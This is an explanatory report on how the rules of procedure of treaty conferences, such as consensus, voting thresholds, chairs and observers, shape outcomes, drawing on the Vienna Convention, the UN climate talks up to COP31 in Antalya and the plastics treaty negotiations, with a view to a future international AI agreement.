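# How procedural rules of treaty bodies would shape an international AI agreement

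## How treaty conferences make decisions

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. When more than a few states want one, they usually write it at a conference, under rules of procedure that set out who may take part, how meetings run and how the participants make decisions. A treaty may also create standing organs, called treaty bodies, such as a regular meeting of its member states, a council or a permanent staff. These have rules of procedure too. International work on artificial intelligence is new, with one Council of Europe convention and some early talks at the United Nations, so most of the evidence on how such rules affect an agreement comes from older subjects, including the climate, the ozone layer and chemical weapons.

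### From mandate to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty that governs how states make treaties, shows the usual stages of the process. The first stage was a mandate, which came in December 1966 when the UN General Assembly decided to convene a conference. The Assembly already had draft articles from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A UN review of treaty-making found that conferences convened by the Assembly and other UN bodies had produced more treaties than any other route, and that most of those conferences also worked from a draft prepared elsewhere.

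A negotiating conference writes a treaty before anyone is bound by it. According to the Final Act of the Vienna conference on the law of treaties (United Nations, 1969), 103 states attended the first session in 1968 and 110 attended the second in 1969. The conference adopted the text on 22 May 1969, a step that settles only a treaty's wording.

The Convention opened for signature the next day. Under most modern treaties, a signature does not bind the state either. It expresses a willingness "to continue the treaty-making process", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory's one duty is not to defeat the purpose of the treaty unless and until it makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, by depositing a formal document of acceptance. The gap between signature and ratification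 gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

Ratification does not take full effect until the treaty enters into force and becomes binding. The official British printing of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) records that the United Kingdom ratified the Convention in June 1971 and that it entered into force in January 1980, eight and a half years later.

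These stages matter because a state outvoted at a conference does not have to accept the result. The commentary in the International Law Commission's 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* states that a vote for the final text is "not in any sense an expression of the State's agreement to be bound". The same must hold for a vote against. France cast the only vote against the Vienna Convention in 1969 and had still not joined it half a century later. Article 34 of the Convention contains the general principle that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

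A majority at a negotiating conference can adopt a treaty text, but it cannot make states join. States still fight over the voting rule because other governments and campaigners can press a reluctant state to sign an adopted text, and a treaty rule can in time bind outsiders if states come to accept it as customary law. The majority also worries that the states it outvotes may be the ones whose participation the treaty most needs.

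Negotiators can address that worry in the clause on entry into force. Without one, a treaty takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, notes that this default has never applied to any of the roughly 500 treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal consent is so hard to get. Most treaties instead require consent from a set number of states. A 1956 convention on slavery required two, the 2003 tobacco convention forty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. Some also require particular states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

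The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the strictest condition for entry into force of these treaties. All 44 states named in an annex must ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Any one of those states can hold up the treaty just by not ratifying it, with no need to vote against it.

After a treaty enters into force, the parties, meaning the states it binds, meet regularly as the conference of the parties, which supervises and develops the treaty. This is a separate body from the negotiating conference. Only parties can vote in it, and they must agree on its rules afresh. For the 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas, the drafting of these rules was well under way before the parties first met. The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties to the Agreement* (2025), a working draft, puts square brackets around the wording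 on which delegations still differed, including whether the conference should meet every year or every two years. Such disagreements can last a very long time. For example, the parties to the climate convention have never agreed on their voting rules.

Being outvoted can have greater consequences for a state at this stage than at adoption. By default, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. But states can write a treaty under which a majority decision binds every party, or every party except those that opt out by objecting before a deadline. A government that ratifies such a treaty consents in advance to being outvoted on some decisions.

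### Consensus and voting

Before a conference can vote on a text, it needs a voting rule, which raises the question of what majority should choose that rule. When the International Law Commission debated this problem in 1959, one member said that very few conferences had broken up over the voting rule but that it had caused "considerable difficulty and delay" at many, according to the summary record.

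By 1966 the International Law Commission had proposed that large conferences adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, and that changing this rule should also take two thirds. Unanimity had once been the general rule, and the Commission kept it for treaties between a few states, but it thought unanimity unrealistic for large conferences, where majority voting had become normal. Some members wanted to let a simple majority change the voting rule. Others objected that a simple majority could then vote to adopt the treaty by a simple majority, overriding a large minority, and the Commission accepted their objection.

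Under Article 9(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the default is that a conference adopts a treaty text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless it decides by the same majority to apply a different rule. States that abstain do not count as voting. When an organ of an international organisation adopts a treaty, as the UN General Assembly did with the Genocide Convention, the organ's own voting rule applies instead. States therefore have a reason to care about where a negotiation takes place.

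In practice, most UN bodies try to avoid voting and work by consensus, which means they take a decision without a vote because no state formally objects. People often confuse this with unanimity, which means that a vote is held and nobody votes no. A note by the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, collects the opinions of UN lawyers, who agree that a delegation can dislike a text, have its reservations put on record and still let the decision through. France did this in 1987 over a draft convention on bills of exchange. It listed the draft's shortcomings and warned that they would discourage states from joining, but did not block the decision.

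When a treaty conference decides by consensus, the chair announces that the meeting seems ready to adopt the text. Any delegation that wants to stop the adoption must object at that point, and those that stay silent are treated as going along with it.

The effect of an objection depends on the rules. In an ordinary UN body, any member may demand a vote, and the body must hold one no matter how many other members would rather not. Where the rules allow decisions only by consensus, no one can demand a vote, so one objection blocks the decision. The UNCITRAL note repeats a warning that a single participant can then "hold the others to ransom".

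The usual compromise is a last-resort vote, allowed only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. A typical version is rule 38 of the UN Environment Programme's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024), written for the plastics treaty talks. The committee must make every effort to agree on matters of substance by consensus. If it has exhausted those efforts, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Procedural matters need only a simple majority, but settling a dispute over whether a question is one of substance or procedure also takes a two-thirds vote. By mid-2024 the committee had not formally adopted any of these rules and was applying them provisionally, partly because its members disagreed about rule 38.

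A body can have the right to vote for decades and hardly use it. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to vote where consensus failed, but up to 2007 it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its own offices. When it could not agree on parts of a draft convention, it put them in square brackets and left them to a later conference. It is hard to know how much the possibility of a vote softened objections, because such bargaining leaves little trace in the records.

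States that abstain do not count as present and voting. If 190 states are in the room and 40 abstain, every threshold applies to the remaining 150.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 76 | 75 |
| Two thirds | 100 | 51 |
| Three quarters | 113 | 38 |
| Consensus | no vote | 1 formal objection |

With 150 votes cast, a two-thirds majority requires 100 votes in favor, so 51 votes against defeat a proposal. A three-quarters majority requires 113 (112.5 rounded up), so 38 votes against are enough. Under a simple majority, a proposal fails if the vote is tied at 75 each.

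If 40 of the 190 states at a conference abstain, 100 votes make a two-thirds majority of those voting, which is just over half of all the states there. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft would have been much stricter, requiring two thirds of the states participating in the conference. That would be 127 of 190, so with 40 states abstaining, 24 no votes would be enough to block a text. Under that wording, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The wording that states accepted in 1969 counts only states present and voting, so a government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to be blamed for blocking it can abstain and make the text easier to pass.

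The 27 members of the European Union normally vote together, and they alone would be more than halfway to the 51.

### Chair, staff and observers

Under the plastics rules, the committee elects a chair and ten vice-chairs, who together form the bureau, a small steering group with two members from each of the five UN regional groups and one for small island states. The chair opens and closes sessions, gives delegates the floor, puts questions to the vote, announces decisions and rules on points of order (complaints that the meeting is breaking its own rules). A delegate can appeal against a ruling, but the ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overturns it. The chair has no vote and remains under the committee's authority, but has a good deal of influence over the outcome because the chair judges whether efforts at consensus are over and whether a delegate raised a hand in time.

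The secretariat is the permanent staff, and much of its work is clerical, such as convening sessions, translating and circulating papers, and keeping the archive. It can also contribute to discussions. Under rule 16 of the UNEP draft, the head of the programme may make statements to the committee on any matter under consideration, subject to the chair's control of the debate. Under the high seas draft, the secretariat prepares the provisional agenda in agreement with the president and reports on what each substantive item would cost before the parties consider it. Some treaties go much further and let their staff inspect or propose measures.

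Observers take part without a vote. They can be states outside the treaty, international organisations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), companies or universities, and they are admitted through a procedure called accreditation. The General Assembly invited UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies to the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, and the United Nations record lists no NGO among those that accepted. Later practice is broader. For example, the United Nations draft rules for the high seas allow scientists, civil society and Indigenous Peoples to ask to attend. Those admitted may attend meetings, receive the documents, submit written views and speak when the president invites them.

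NGOs usually gain access to UN conferences through consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the council to consult NGOs, and a 1996 council resolution sets the terms. An NGO applies to a committee of 19 states, which makes a recommendation to the council. Successful applicants get general status if they work across most of the council's fields, special status if they work in a few, and otherwise a place on a roster. Under the resolution, NGOs with status should as a rule be accredited to UN conferences, while others may apply to each conference separately.

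Under a non-objection rule, one state's objection can keep an applicant out, even an NGO that has worked on the subject for years.

Treaty bodies differ mainly in four ways. The first is whether they decide by consensus or by majority, and a majority of whom. The second is who can block an outcome, whether by a formal objection, by enough no votes or by declining to ratify. The third is who may watch and speak, and which governments can stop them. The fourth is what staff may do on their own initiative, from circulating papers to opening an inspection.

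## Climate talks: a voting rule never adopted

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is the 1992 treaty under which governments hold their annual climate summits. Each summit is a numbered meeting of the conference of the parties, or COP. COP1 met in Berlin in 1995 and COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Most other environmental treaties let the parties vote if they fail to reach consensus. The climate parties cannot do this for most decisions of substance because they have never agreed on a voting rule, which they have disputed since before COP1.

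The convention made the dispute hard to end because Article 7 required COP1 to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. Any party that opposes voting can therefore block the rule that would allow it. At a negotiating conference, by contrast, two thirds of the states voting can settle such a question.

### Draft rule 42

Cambridge researcher Joanna Depledge recounts in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (2024) that the draft rules looked routine at first. The secretariat modelled them on the rules of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and draft rule 42 allowed the usual two-thirds majority vote as a last resort. States had the same option while they negotiated the climate convention itself, but they never used it.

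UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) puts all of rule 42 in square brackets and gives two alternatives for matters of substance. Alternative A keeps the last-resort vote, with further brackets inside it. Adopting a protocol, a separate treaty attached to the convention, would require either consensus or a three-quarters majority, and decisions on funding for developing countries would require consensus. Alternative B would require consensus on all matters of substance except financial ones, which a two-thirds majority could settle.

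Behind the alternatives lay two quarrels. Oil exporters feared losing votes on emissions, and donor governments feared losing votes on money.

The oil exporters, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, with Nigeria, Iran and other OPEC members, opposed any last-resort vote. They had a clear motive to do so then, because COP1 was about to decide whether to negotiate a stronger treaty, and Germany and the small island states had already tabled drafts with binding emission targets for developed countries. Two lawyers writing at the time, Sebastian Oberthür and Hermann Ott, concluded that the Saudis and Kuwaitis wanted protocols to need consensus so that they could go on blocking any ambitious treaty. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them. According to Depledge, the lobbyists openly passed notes to the two delegations or whispered in their ears during meetings,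 prompting one objection after another, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

The United States and France led the donors who insisted on consensus for financial decisions, while developing countries wanted votes. Many delegations were coming to favor a double majority, which would require a financial decision to win a majority of donors and a majority of recipients. The United States and some EU governments refused. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones. This appealed to developing countries, but donors could never accept it because they would always be outvoted. Angela Merkel, who presided over COP1 as Germany's environment minister, could not break the deadlock. Negotiators of the plastics treaty have since run into a similar dispute.

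With no agreement on the rules of procedure, COP1 decided to "apply" the draft rules, except for rule 42, without adopting them. Every COP since has done the same. The parties therefore follow the draft rules on the agenda, the quorum and observers. Two thirds of the parties must be present for a decision, and observers are admitted unless at least a third of the parties present object. The parties apply none of rule 42, not even its less contested paragraphs, such as the one that lets a simple majority decide matters of procedure. "Adoption of the rules of procedure" is now the oldest unresolved item on the COP's agenda.

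The parties had become so wary of voting that they held their only substantive vote under another name. COP1 had to choose a location for the secretariat, and the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, insisted that the ballot was "not a decision or a vote" but an "informal confidential survey". Three rounds eliminated Montevideo, Toronto and Geneva in turn, and the secretariat went to Bonn.

### The seven-eighths compromise

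Chen Chimutengwende (1997), in *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure*, reported on months of consultations he held with ministers as the Zimbabwean president of COP2. He found eight positions, ranging from consensus on everything to a two-thirds majority on everything, with several kinds of double majority in between. He put two options to the parties, both covering all matters of substance, including new protocols and money.

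One was a three-quarters majority, and the other was seven eighths, which he thought large enough to reassure any group that feared the rest would ignore its concerns. The convention then had 171 parties. A seven-eighths majority would have required 150 votes if all of them voted, or 100 if only the quorum of 114 turned up and voted.

In the first case 22 votes against would have blocked a decision, and in the second 15. OPEC, with eleven members in 1997, would have needed allies either way, while the European Union, then fifteen states, could have blocked a decision alone at a bare quorum. Chimutengwende wrote that he had detected "a certain interest" in the idea. But the oil exporters already had a rule under which a single objection could be enough to block a decision, so even a low blocking threshold would have given them less power.

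As a smaller step, he also suggested that COP3 adopt all the rules except two paragraphs, one on majorities for matters of substance and one on the make-up of the bureau, where fossil fuel exporters wanted a seat to match the one for small island states. That would at least have given the parties an agreed way to vote on procedure. The parties kept to their positions at COP3 in Kyoto, and even the uncontroversial rules are still drafts.

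### What chairs did instead

Without a voting rule, decisions depend on what counts as consensus, and the climate parties have no binding definition of it. A 2017 handbook for their presiding officers uses the ordinary UN meaning, but in practice the president of a COP decides when to declare a decision adopted, and presidents have sometimes done so despite objections.

States adopted the climate convention in 1992 while a handful of delegations, mainly OPEC members and Malaysia, waved their nameplates in protest. But at COP15 in Copenhagen in 2009, six countries declared their opposition to the Copenhagen Accord, a political deal struck among leaders. That was enough to prevent its adoption, and the conference only took note of it.

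A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to the package of decisions called the Cancún Agreements. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican president of the COP, overruled it. She said that consensus "does not mean unanimity", the same words used in Chimutengwende's 1997 note, and that one delegation had no right of veto. In Doha in 2012, as the COP was about to adopt an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, Russia asked for the floor with support from Belarus and Ukraine. The president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, ignored the request and gavelled the amendment through.

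The Doha case is odd because Al-Attiyah had a legal alternative to his ruling. The Kyoto Protocol follows the convention's rule for amendments, which allows a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. Three objectors could not have blocked the amendment that way, and Russia would have lost a vote instead of receiving a ruling it could dispute.

No fixed number of objectors determined whether presidents pressed on or gave way. Al-Attiyah overruled three countries, but three were enough to stop COP24 in 2018 from "welcoming" a major scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The three at COP24 were Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. It seems that presidents consider who is objecting as well as how many, and that a small or isolated state has a weaker veto than a large one. Sometimes presidents do not check for objections at all. Depledge, in *To reform climate COPs, we should start with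 the voting rules*, recalls that the president of COP29 in 2024 adopted a new finance goal without looking up. A year earlier, COP28 adopted its main decision while the small island states were out of the room.

Russia retaliated in Bonn in June 2013, at a meeting of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, the standing committee that prepares many of the COP's decisions. It proposed a new agenda item on how the parties make decisions, and delegates argued over whether to admit it. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, raised a point of order and asked to get on with substantive work. The Polish chair, Tomasz Chruszczow, ruled that the debate should continue. The bloc challenged his ruling, and he called a show of hands under draft rule 34, which covers appeals against the chair. It was one of the very few votes in the history of the talks. Most delegations seem to have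 abstained, and Depledge suspects that many did not know what to do. The ruling stood, and the argument took up the committee's entire session.

The next COP took up Russia's item, and parties have consulted on it every year since without result. Threatening a procedural vote has sometimes worked better than holding one. In 2012 the parties could not agree on who should chair the group that later negotiated the Paris Agreement. They settled on co-chairs after the South African ambassador threatened to put the matter to a vote.

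### Amending the convention instead

In 2011, after the disputes in Copenhagen and Cancún, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed a way around the deadlock. Adopting the rules of procedure requires consensus, but the parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote. That majority could therefore add a voting rule to the convention itself by amending Articles 7 and 18, and Saudi Arabia could not block it alone.

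The difficulty would come afterwards, because an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. Some parties would be under the voting rule and others would not, and a state outside it could argue that decisions taken by vote did not apply to it. Depledge calls the likely result a "confusing mosaic". Lawyers could probably have found ways to manage this, but the proposal did not get far enough for them to try. After two rounds of consultations it still lacked support, and since 2018 the parties have held it "in abeyance", keeping it on the agenda without discussing it. They did so again on the opening day of COP31.

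Oil exporters are therefore only part of the reason the talks have no voting rule. A single party has been able to block the adoption of rule 42, but defeating an amendment to the convention would take about a quarter of the parties, and supporters of voting have never felt confident enough to put one to a vote.

### Antalya, November 2026

COP31 had two presidents, Turkish environment minister Murat Kurum and Australian climate minister Chris Bowen, who ran the negotiations. From October they planned a cover decision, a broad political text that a presidency can propose on top of the formal agenda. They asked every country what it should contain, and almost all of them answered. The resulting Antalya Pact grew to 98 paragraphs and absorbed most of the disputes that delegates could not settle in the negotiating rooms (Tavera and Parra, *El fracaso de Antalya*, 2026).

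The final draft set a target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035 and called for carbon capture on the scale of billions of tonnes. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) notes that the draft did not explicitly mention a transition away from fossil fuels, although the parties had accepted that phrase in Dubai three years before. The draft recalled the Dubai decision only as a whole.

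The closing session began on Sunday 22 November, two days late. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations as rejecting the Pact. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN conferences, names the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) quotes Kurum's conclusion: "I understand that there is no agreement on this text." Unlike Espinosa in Cancún, he did not try to overrule anyone, and with 27 EU states among the objectors he could hardly have claimed a consensus. The COP did adopt narrower decisions that nobody opposed, on matters such as adaptation and just transition.

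For thirty years the usual complaint had been that consensus let oil producers weaken climate decisions. This time, states that wanted stronger language blocked the text, which the oil producers were ready to accept. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *A billion tonnes of carbon capture made the draft* that OPEC's secretary general defended the draft afterwards. But the producers had already used their leverage while the presidency was writing the text. Bowen told Australian television that the EU and others had insisted on the fossil fuel wording, and that Saudi Arabia had answered that "these words must be out".

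The two sides therefore disagreed about who was to blame. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by the researcher Jen Iris Allan, describes a closing session in which countries argued over why the Pact had failed, since everyone knew beforehand that it would. The EU, Panama and some island states said it failed because it would not name fossil fuels. The African Group, which speaks for 54 countries, blamed rich governments for not paying what they had promised. The draft would have tripled finance for climate adaptation by 2035, but it set no baseline or amount, and negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

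How the session was chaired affected which story people heard. The EU took the floor almost as soon as Kurum began to introduce the Pact. When the African Group tried to speak next, Kurum cut off Ghana's minister about a minute into her statement, and he seemed to Allan not to know how to handle the group's point of order. Under draft rule 34, he should have ruled on it at once. By the time developing countries made their case about money, the EU delegation had gone out to the television cameras.

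Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group usually critical of rich countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to reject any text without a roadmap for the fossil fuel transition and claimed that 130 countries supported it, although groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the demand. Allan, who has no obvious reason to favour that side, also thinks the figure was overstated. Around 130 countries had signed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, but far fewer objected to the Pact. Tavera and Parra spread the blame more widely, over an EU that brought no new money, a divided Latin America and a presidency that staked the summit on a text nobody had asked for. Their version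 fits the evidence best. The Marshall Islands, for example, objected to the support for oil and gas but also complained that its partners had come "with empty hands".

Parties also debated the rules in Antalya. On 12 November Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options, and Monaco agreed, according to a Bulletin report quoted in *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). The Arab Group answered that consensus was the only way forward. The Environmental Integrity Group, a small bloc that includes Mexico, proposed adopting the draft rules with the voting rule included. In a letter sent before the final session, Panama demanded simple-majority votes wherever consensus failed and said it would object to, and so in effect veto, any decision that left the present rules unchanged. Peru also raised the voting rule on the record, according to *The Pacific COP that wasn't* (Goodfellow, 2026), while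 Vanuatu told the closing session that consensus "must never come at the expense of our people's survival".

None of this led to a formal change. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) describes separate consultations on reforming the whole process, in which Russia put on record that it would not support any substantive outcome. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and India denied that views were converging. A group of Latin American countries and Switzerland wanted the results written into the cover decision, which then failed. The parties also could not agree on Russia's old agenda item on decision-making. Under draft rule 16, unfinished items go automatically onto the next session's agenda, so it will come back at COP32 in 2027.

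Pressure for change has grown since. In early December the convention's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, said the talks needed a reset, and independent experts called for new voting rules (Berwyn, 2026, *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset*).

### Would voting help?

Luke Kemp, a researcher on climate politics, has argued for majority voting in these talks, while Antto Vihma, who has studied how they reach decisions, doubts it is politically possible. Depledge has some sympathy with both. In her 2025 article she calls for a seven-eighths majority, or a majority of both developed and developing countries, and believes such a rule would "almost certainly" have produced much stronger language over the years. But she told the environmental news site Grist that adopting the rules of procedure outright was "nigh on impossible", and that the lack of voting was not the main reason for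 the talks' slow progress.

Kemp's argument is strongest where a few states held out against nearly everyone, as in Copenhagen or over the scientific report in 2018. A voting rule could also help even if no one used it. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote. The treaties on hazardous waste and toxic chemicals seem to support this. Their parties can vote but seldom do, and they have still restricted trade in hazardous waste and phased out a number of toxic chemicals. A government that is happy with the status quo can simply wait if it holds a veto, but it has a reason to bargain if it can be outvoted.

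Antalya is a harder case. The convention now has 198 parties, and if all of them voted the thresholds would be as follows.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 132 | 67 |
| Three quarters | 149 | 50 |
| Seven eighths | 174 | 25 |

Under draft rule 41, the EU casts 27 votes, one for each member state. It could have blocked the Antalya Pact alone under a seven-eighths rule. The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands would together have had 33 votes, and the Pact could have passed over their objections under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. Many developing countries said they were willing to adopt the Pact despite its flaws.

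The stronger text would probably have done worse in a vote. Even if all 130 or so signatories of the letter had voted for fossil fuel language, they would have been just short of two thirds unless other states abstained, and support for the roadmap was evidently much lower than that. The presidency might have drafted a different text if it had expected a vote. But a majority in these talks does not always want what campaigners for majority voting want, and it would often side against the EU on money. European governments therefore have a reason to be cautious about a reform that many of their own voters would support.

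The record supports Vihma on feasibility. Reformers have tried to adopt the rules, to find a compromise majority and to amend the convention, and every attempt stalled before a vote. The risk that outvoted states would leave is also serious, because the governments most likely to leave are those most committed to oil, gas and coal, and the treaty would lose any influence it had over them. Erika Lennon, a colleague of Blue Sky's, replied in the same Grist article that those governments are not taking part in good faith anyway, and that others weaken their own plans to accommodate them. Consensus has not kept every state in either, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice without ever losing a vote there.

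Losing a vote would also constrain a state less than it might seem, because most COP decisions are political signals and do not bind governments the way a treaty does. Depledge would let dissenting states put their names in a footnote. But a signal loses force when the largest producers have publicly rejected it. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a new emissions target for ships, with more than 60 countries in favor, 16 against and 24 abstaining. The Trump administration opposed the plan, and governments postponed the vote to adopt the regulations by a year.

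## Plastics treaty talks: a disputed voting rule and closed meetings

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which governs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024 that would address the "full life cycle" of plastic. The negotiating committee is now almost two years late and has no agreed draft.

Members of the plastics committee provisionally apply its voting rule but disagree about whether that allows them to vote. The climate parties, by contrast, left their voting rule, draft rule 42, out of the rules they apply.

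### Rules 37 and 38

Draft rule 38 is the last-resort rule described earlier, which allows a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed. A working group in Dakar sent it to the committee in mid-2022 without brackets. The group left open only rule 37, on how the European Union votes.

The dispute is over which member states count towards the EU's votes. The campaign group Pacific Environment (2023) described it more broadly, as being about whether EU states each have a vote or count as a single bloc. Every version in UNEP's draft gives the EU one vote for each member state counted, provided that none of them votes separately. The wording taken from the Minamata Convention on mercury counts all those taking part in the committee, which would normally mean 27 votes. One alternative counts only states accredited and present when the vote takes place, so if five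 EU delegations had gone home, the EU would have 22.

At its first session, in Uruguay in late 2022, the committee put off adopting the rules and agreed to apply them provisionally until it settled what was still open. The provisional rules include Rule 57, which allows the committee to amend or suspend a rule only by consensus.

### Three days in Paris

The second session opened in Paris on 29 May 2023 with an argument over the bureau. Regions usually agree on their candidates and the committee elects them without a ballot, but Eastern Europe had three candidates, including Russia, for two seats, and Russia also challenged the western group's nominees. The committee held two secret ballots and elected Estonia, Georgia, Sweden and the United States, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2023).

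Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil and Iran then led a demand to bracket rule 38.1, the paragraph on substantive votes. China, Russia and several Gulf states joined them. They would not let work on the treaty begin until the committee had recorded their opposition. They feared that voting would silence them early and tie them to a process in which their views no longer counted. A vote could have settled the text without their agreement, though it could not have bound them to the treaty.

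Rwanda, New Zealand, the Cook Islands and others wanted to keep the last-resort vote. *Plastics INC-2 Highlights* (Kantai, Hengesbaugh and colleagues, 2023) reports that Micronesia asked twice whether a simple majority could end the argument under rule 38.2, which covers procedural matters. The Peruvian chair, Gustavo Meza-Cuadra, promised to work towards consensus at every step and sent the matter to informal consultations. UNEP's lawyer, Stadler Trengove, told delegates that the draft rules had legal effect except for bracketed text, and that a plenary could not revise text the committee had already decided on. China said applying rule 38 provisionally was not legal.

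The consultations produced seven options, from keeping the rule to deleting it. Brazil had been among those asking for brackets, but it then proposed talks without the chair. Those talks produced an interpretive statement at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, and the committee adopted it later that day. The statement notes "differing views" on rule 38.1 and adds that if anyone invokes the rule before the committee formally adopts its rules, "members will recall this lack of agreement".

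By the usual count, the dispute took up two of the session's five days. The Council of the European Union's note to ministers, *Second session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (INC-2)* (2023), counts three days, and the groups that were to discuss the treaty's contents did not meet until Wednesday evening.

Governments left Paris with incompatible readings of the statement. India accepted it on the understanding that rule 38.1 would not be applied, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023* (2023). The EU took it to mean that the chair could still put issues to a vote, perhaps near the end of the talks. The Bulletin's analysts thought the statement allowed a vote only if no one opposed it, which would make the rule useless in the cases it was written for.

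The EU's reading fits the documents best. The statement does not suspend the rule or bracket it. At Geneva in 2025 the chair recalled that the draft rules still applied "with the exception of the bracketed text in rule 37", according to UNEP's *Draft report of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2025). Some reporters, including the Bulletin in its account of the same meeting, have described rule 38.1 as bracketed too, but the official record does not support this. The statement's effect was political, in that it gave opponents of voting an agreed text to cite against anyone who tried to use the rule.

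### Busan and Geneva

By late 2023 some oil and petrochemical producers had formed a "like-minded group", which wanted the treaty to address waste but not limit production. Its members include Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran. A larger number of governments wanted to limit production, and many of them also wanted controls on toxic chemicals in plastic.

The session in Busan in late 2024 was supposed to be the last. Dennis Clare, who negotiates for Micronesia, said in Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that opponents of production limits did not even want to discuss the wording. They proposed having no article on the subject. Panama's negotiator, Juan Carlos Monterrey-Gomez, said they had "not moved a centimetre" and asked them to get out of the way. The committee left Busan with a text written by its new chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, and agreed to resume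 talks from that text.

It did so in Geneva in August 2025, with 183 states attending. The chair's entire text was in brackets. Delegates disagreed over whether their mandate covered production, and over money, including a proposal that developing countries that profit from making plastic should help to pay. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, asked to move the article on production out of its contact group and into smaller informal talks.

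On 13 August Vayas circulated a new draft with no production limits and no controls on harmful chemicals. The EU called it unacceptable, and Mexico's negotiator called it "an empty shell". Another draft followed, but the session ended after dawn on 15 August without a treaty. Tuvalu's delegate, Ian Fry, blamed the United States, calling its position "even more regressive than the Saudis" (The Irish Times, *UN talks fail to get agreement for treaty on plastic pollution*, 2025).

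Around 100 countries wanted production limits. If one of them had called for a vote, the chair would first have had to judge that efforts at consensus were exhausted, which would not have been hard to argue after three years of talks. An opponent could have appealed, but overturning the chair takes a majority of those voting, and supporters of limits were a majority of the states in Geneva.

The 100 states in favor would probably have lost the next step, a two-thirds vote. If all 183 states had voted, they would have needed 122 votes. To win with 100, they would have needed at least 33 of the other 83 states to abstain. That was possible, since some governments were undecided, but relying on it would have been risky. The EU would have supplied 27 of the 100 votes, so the dispute over how to count absent EU states could also have affected the result.

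Delegates also had no clean text to vote on. Under draft rule 33, members should normally have a proposal in all six official languages by the day before the session opens, and the chair needs the committee's consent to allow discussion of a later one. Under rule 43, they vote on amendments one at a time, starting with the one furthest from the original proposal, so a text entirely in brackets could require many votes. Even if delegates had settled every vote, they would have produced only a finished draft, because the Environment Assembly's plan leaves adoption to a separate diplomatic conference. In Geneva, one delegate already argued that this conference should be purely ceremonial.

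Nobody tried, which is unsurprising given those odds. Alexandra Harrington, a lawyer who chairs a plastics task force at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, told Eco-Business that the rule only needs "one country that is willing to just put its hand up".

### The ballot for a new chair

Vayas resigned in October 2025, and the committee met in Geneva for one day the following February to replace him. The three candidates were from Chile, Pakistan and Senegal. Kuwait, backed by Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Brazil and others, asked for a pause so that the three could agree on one name, and Saudi Arabia insisted on consensus. More than twenty countries, many of them African, wanted to go straight to a secret ballot.

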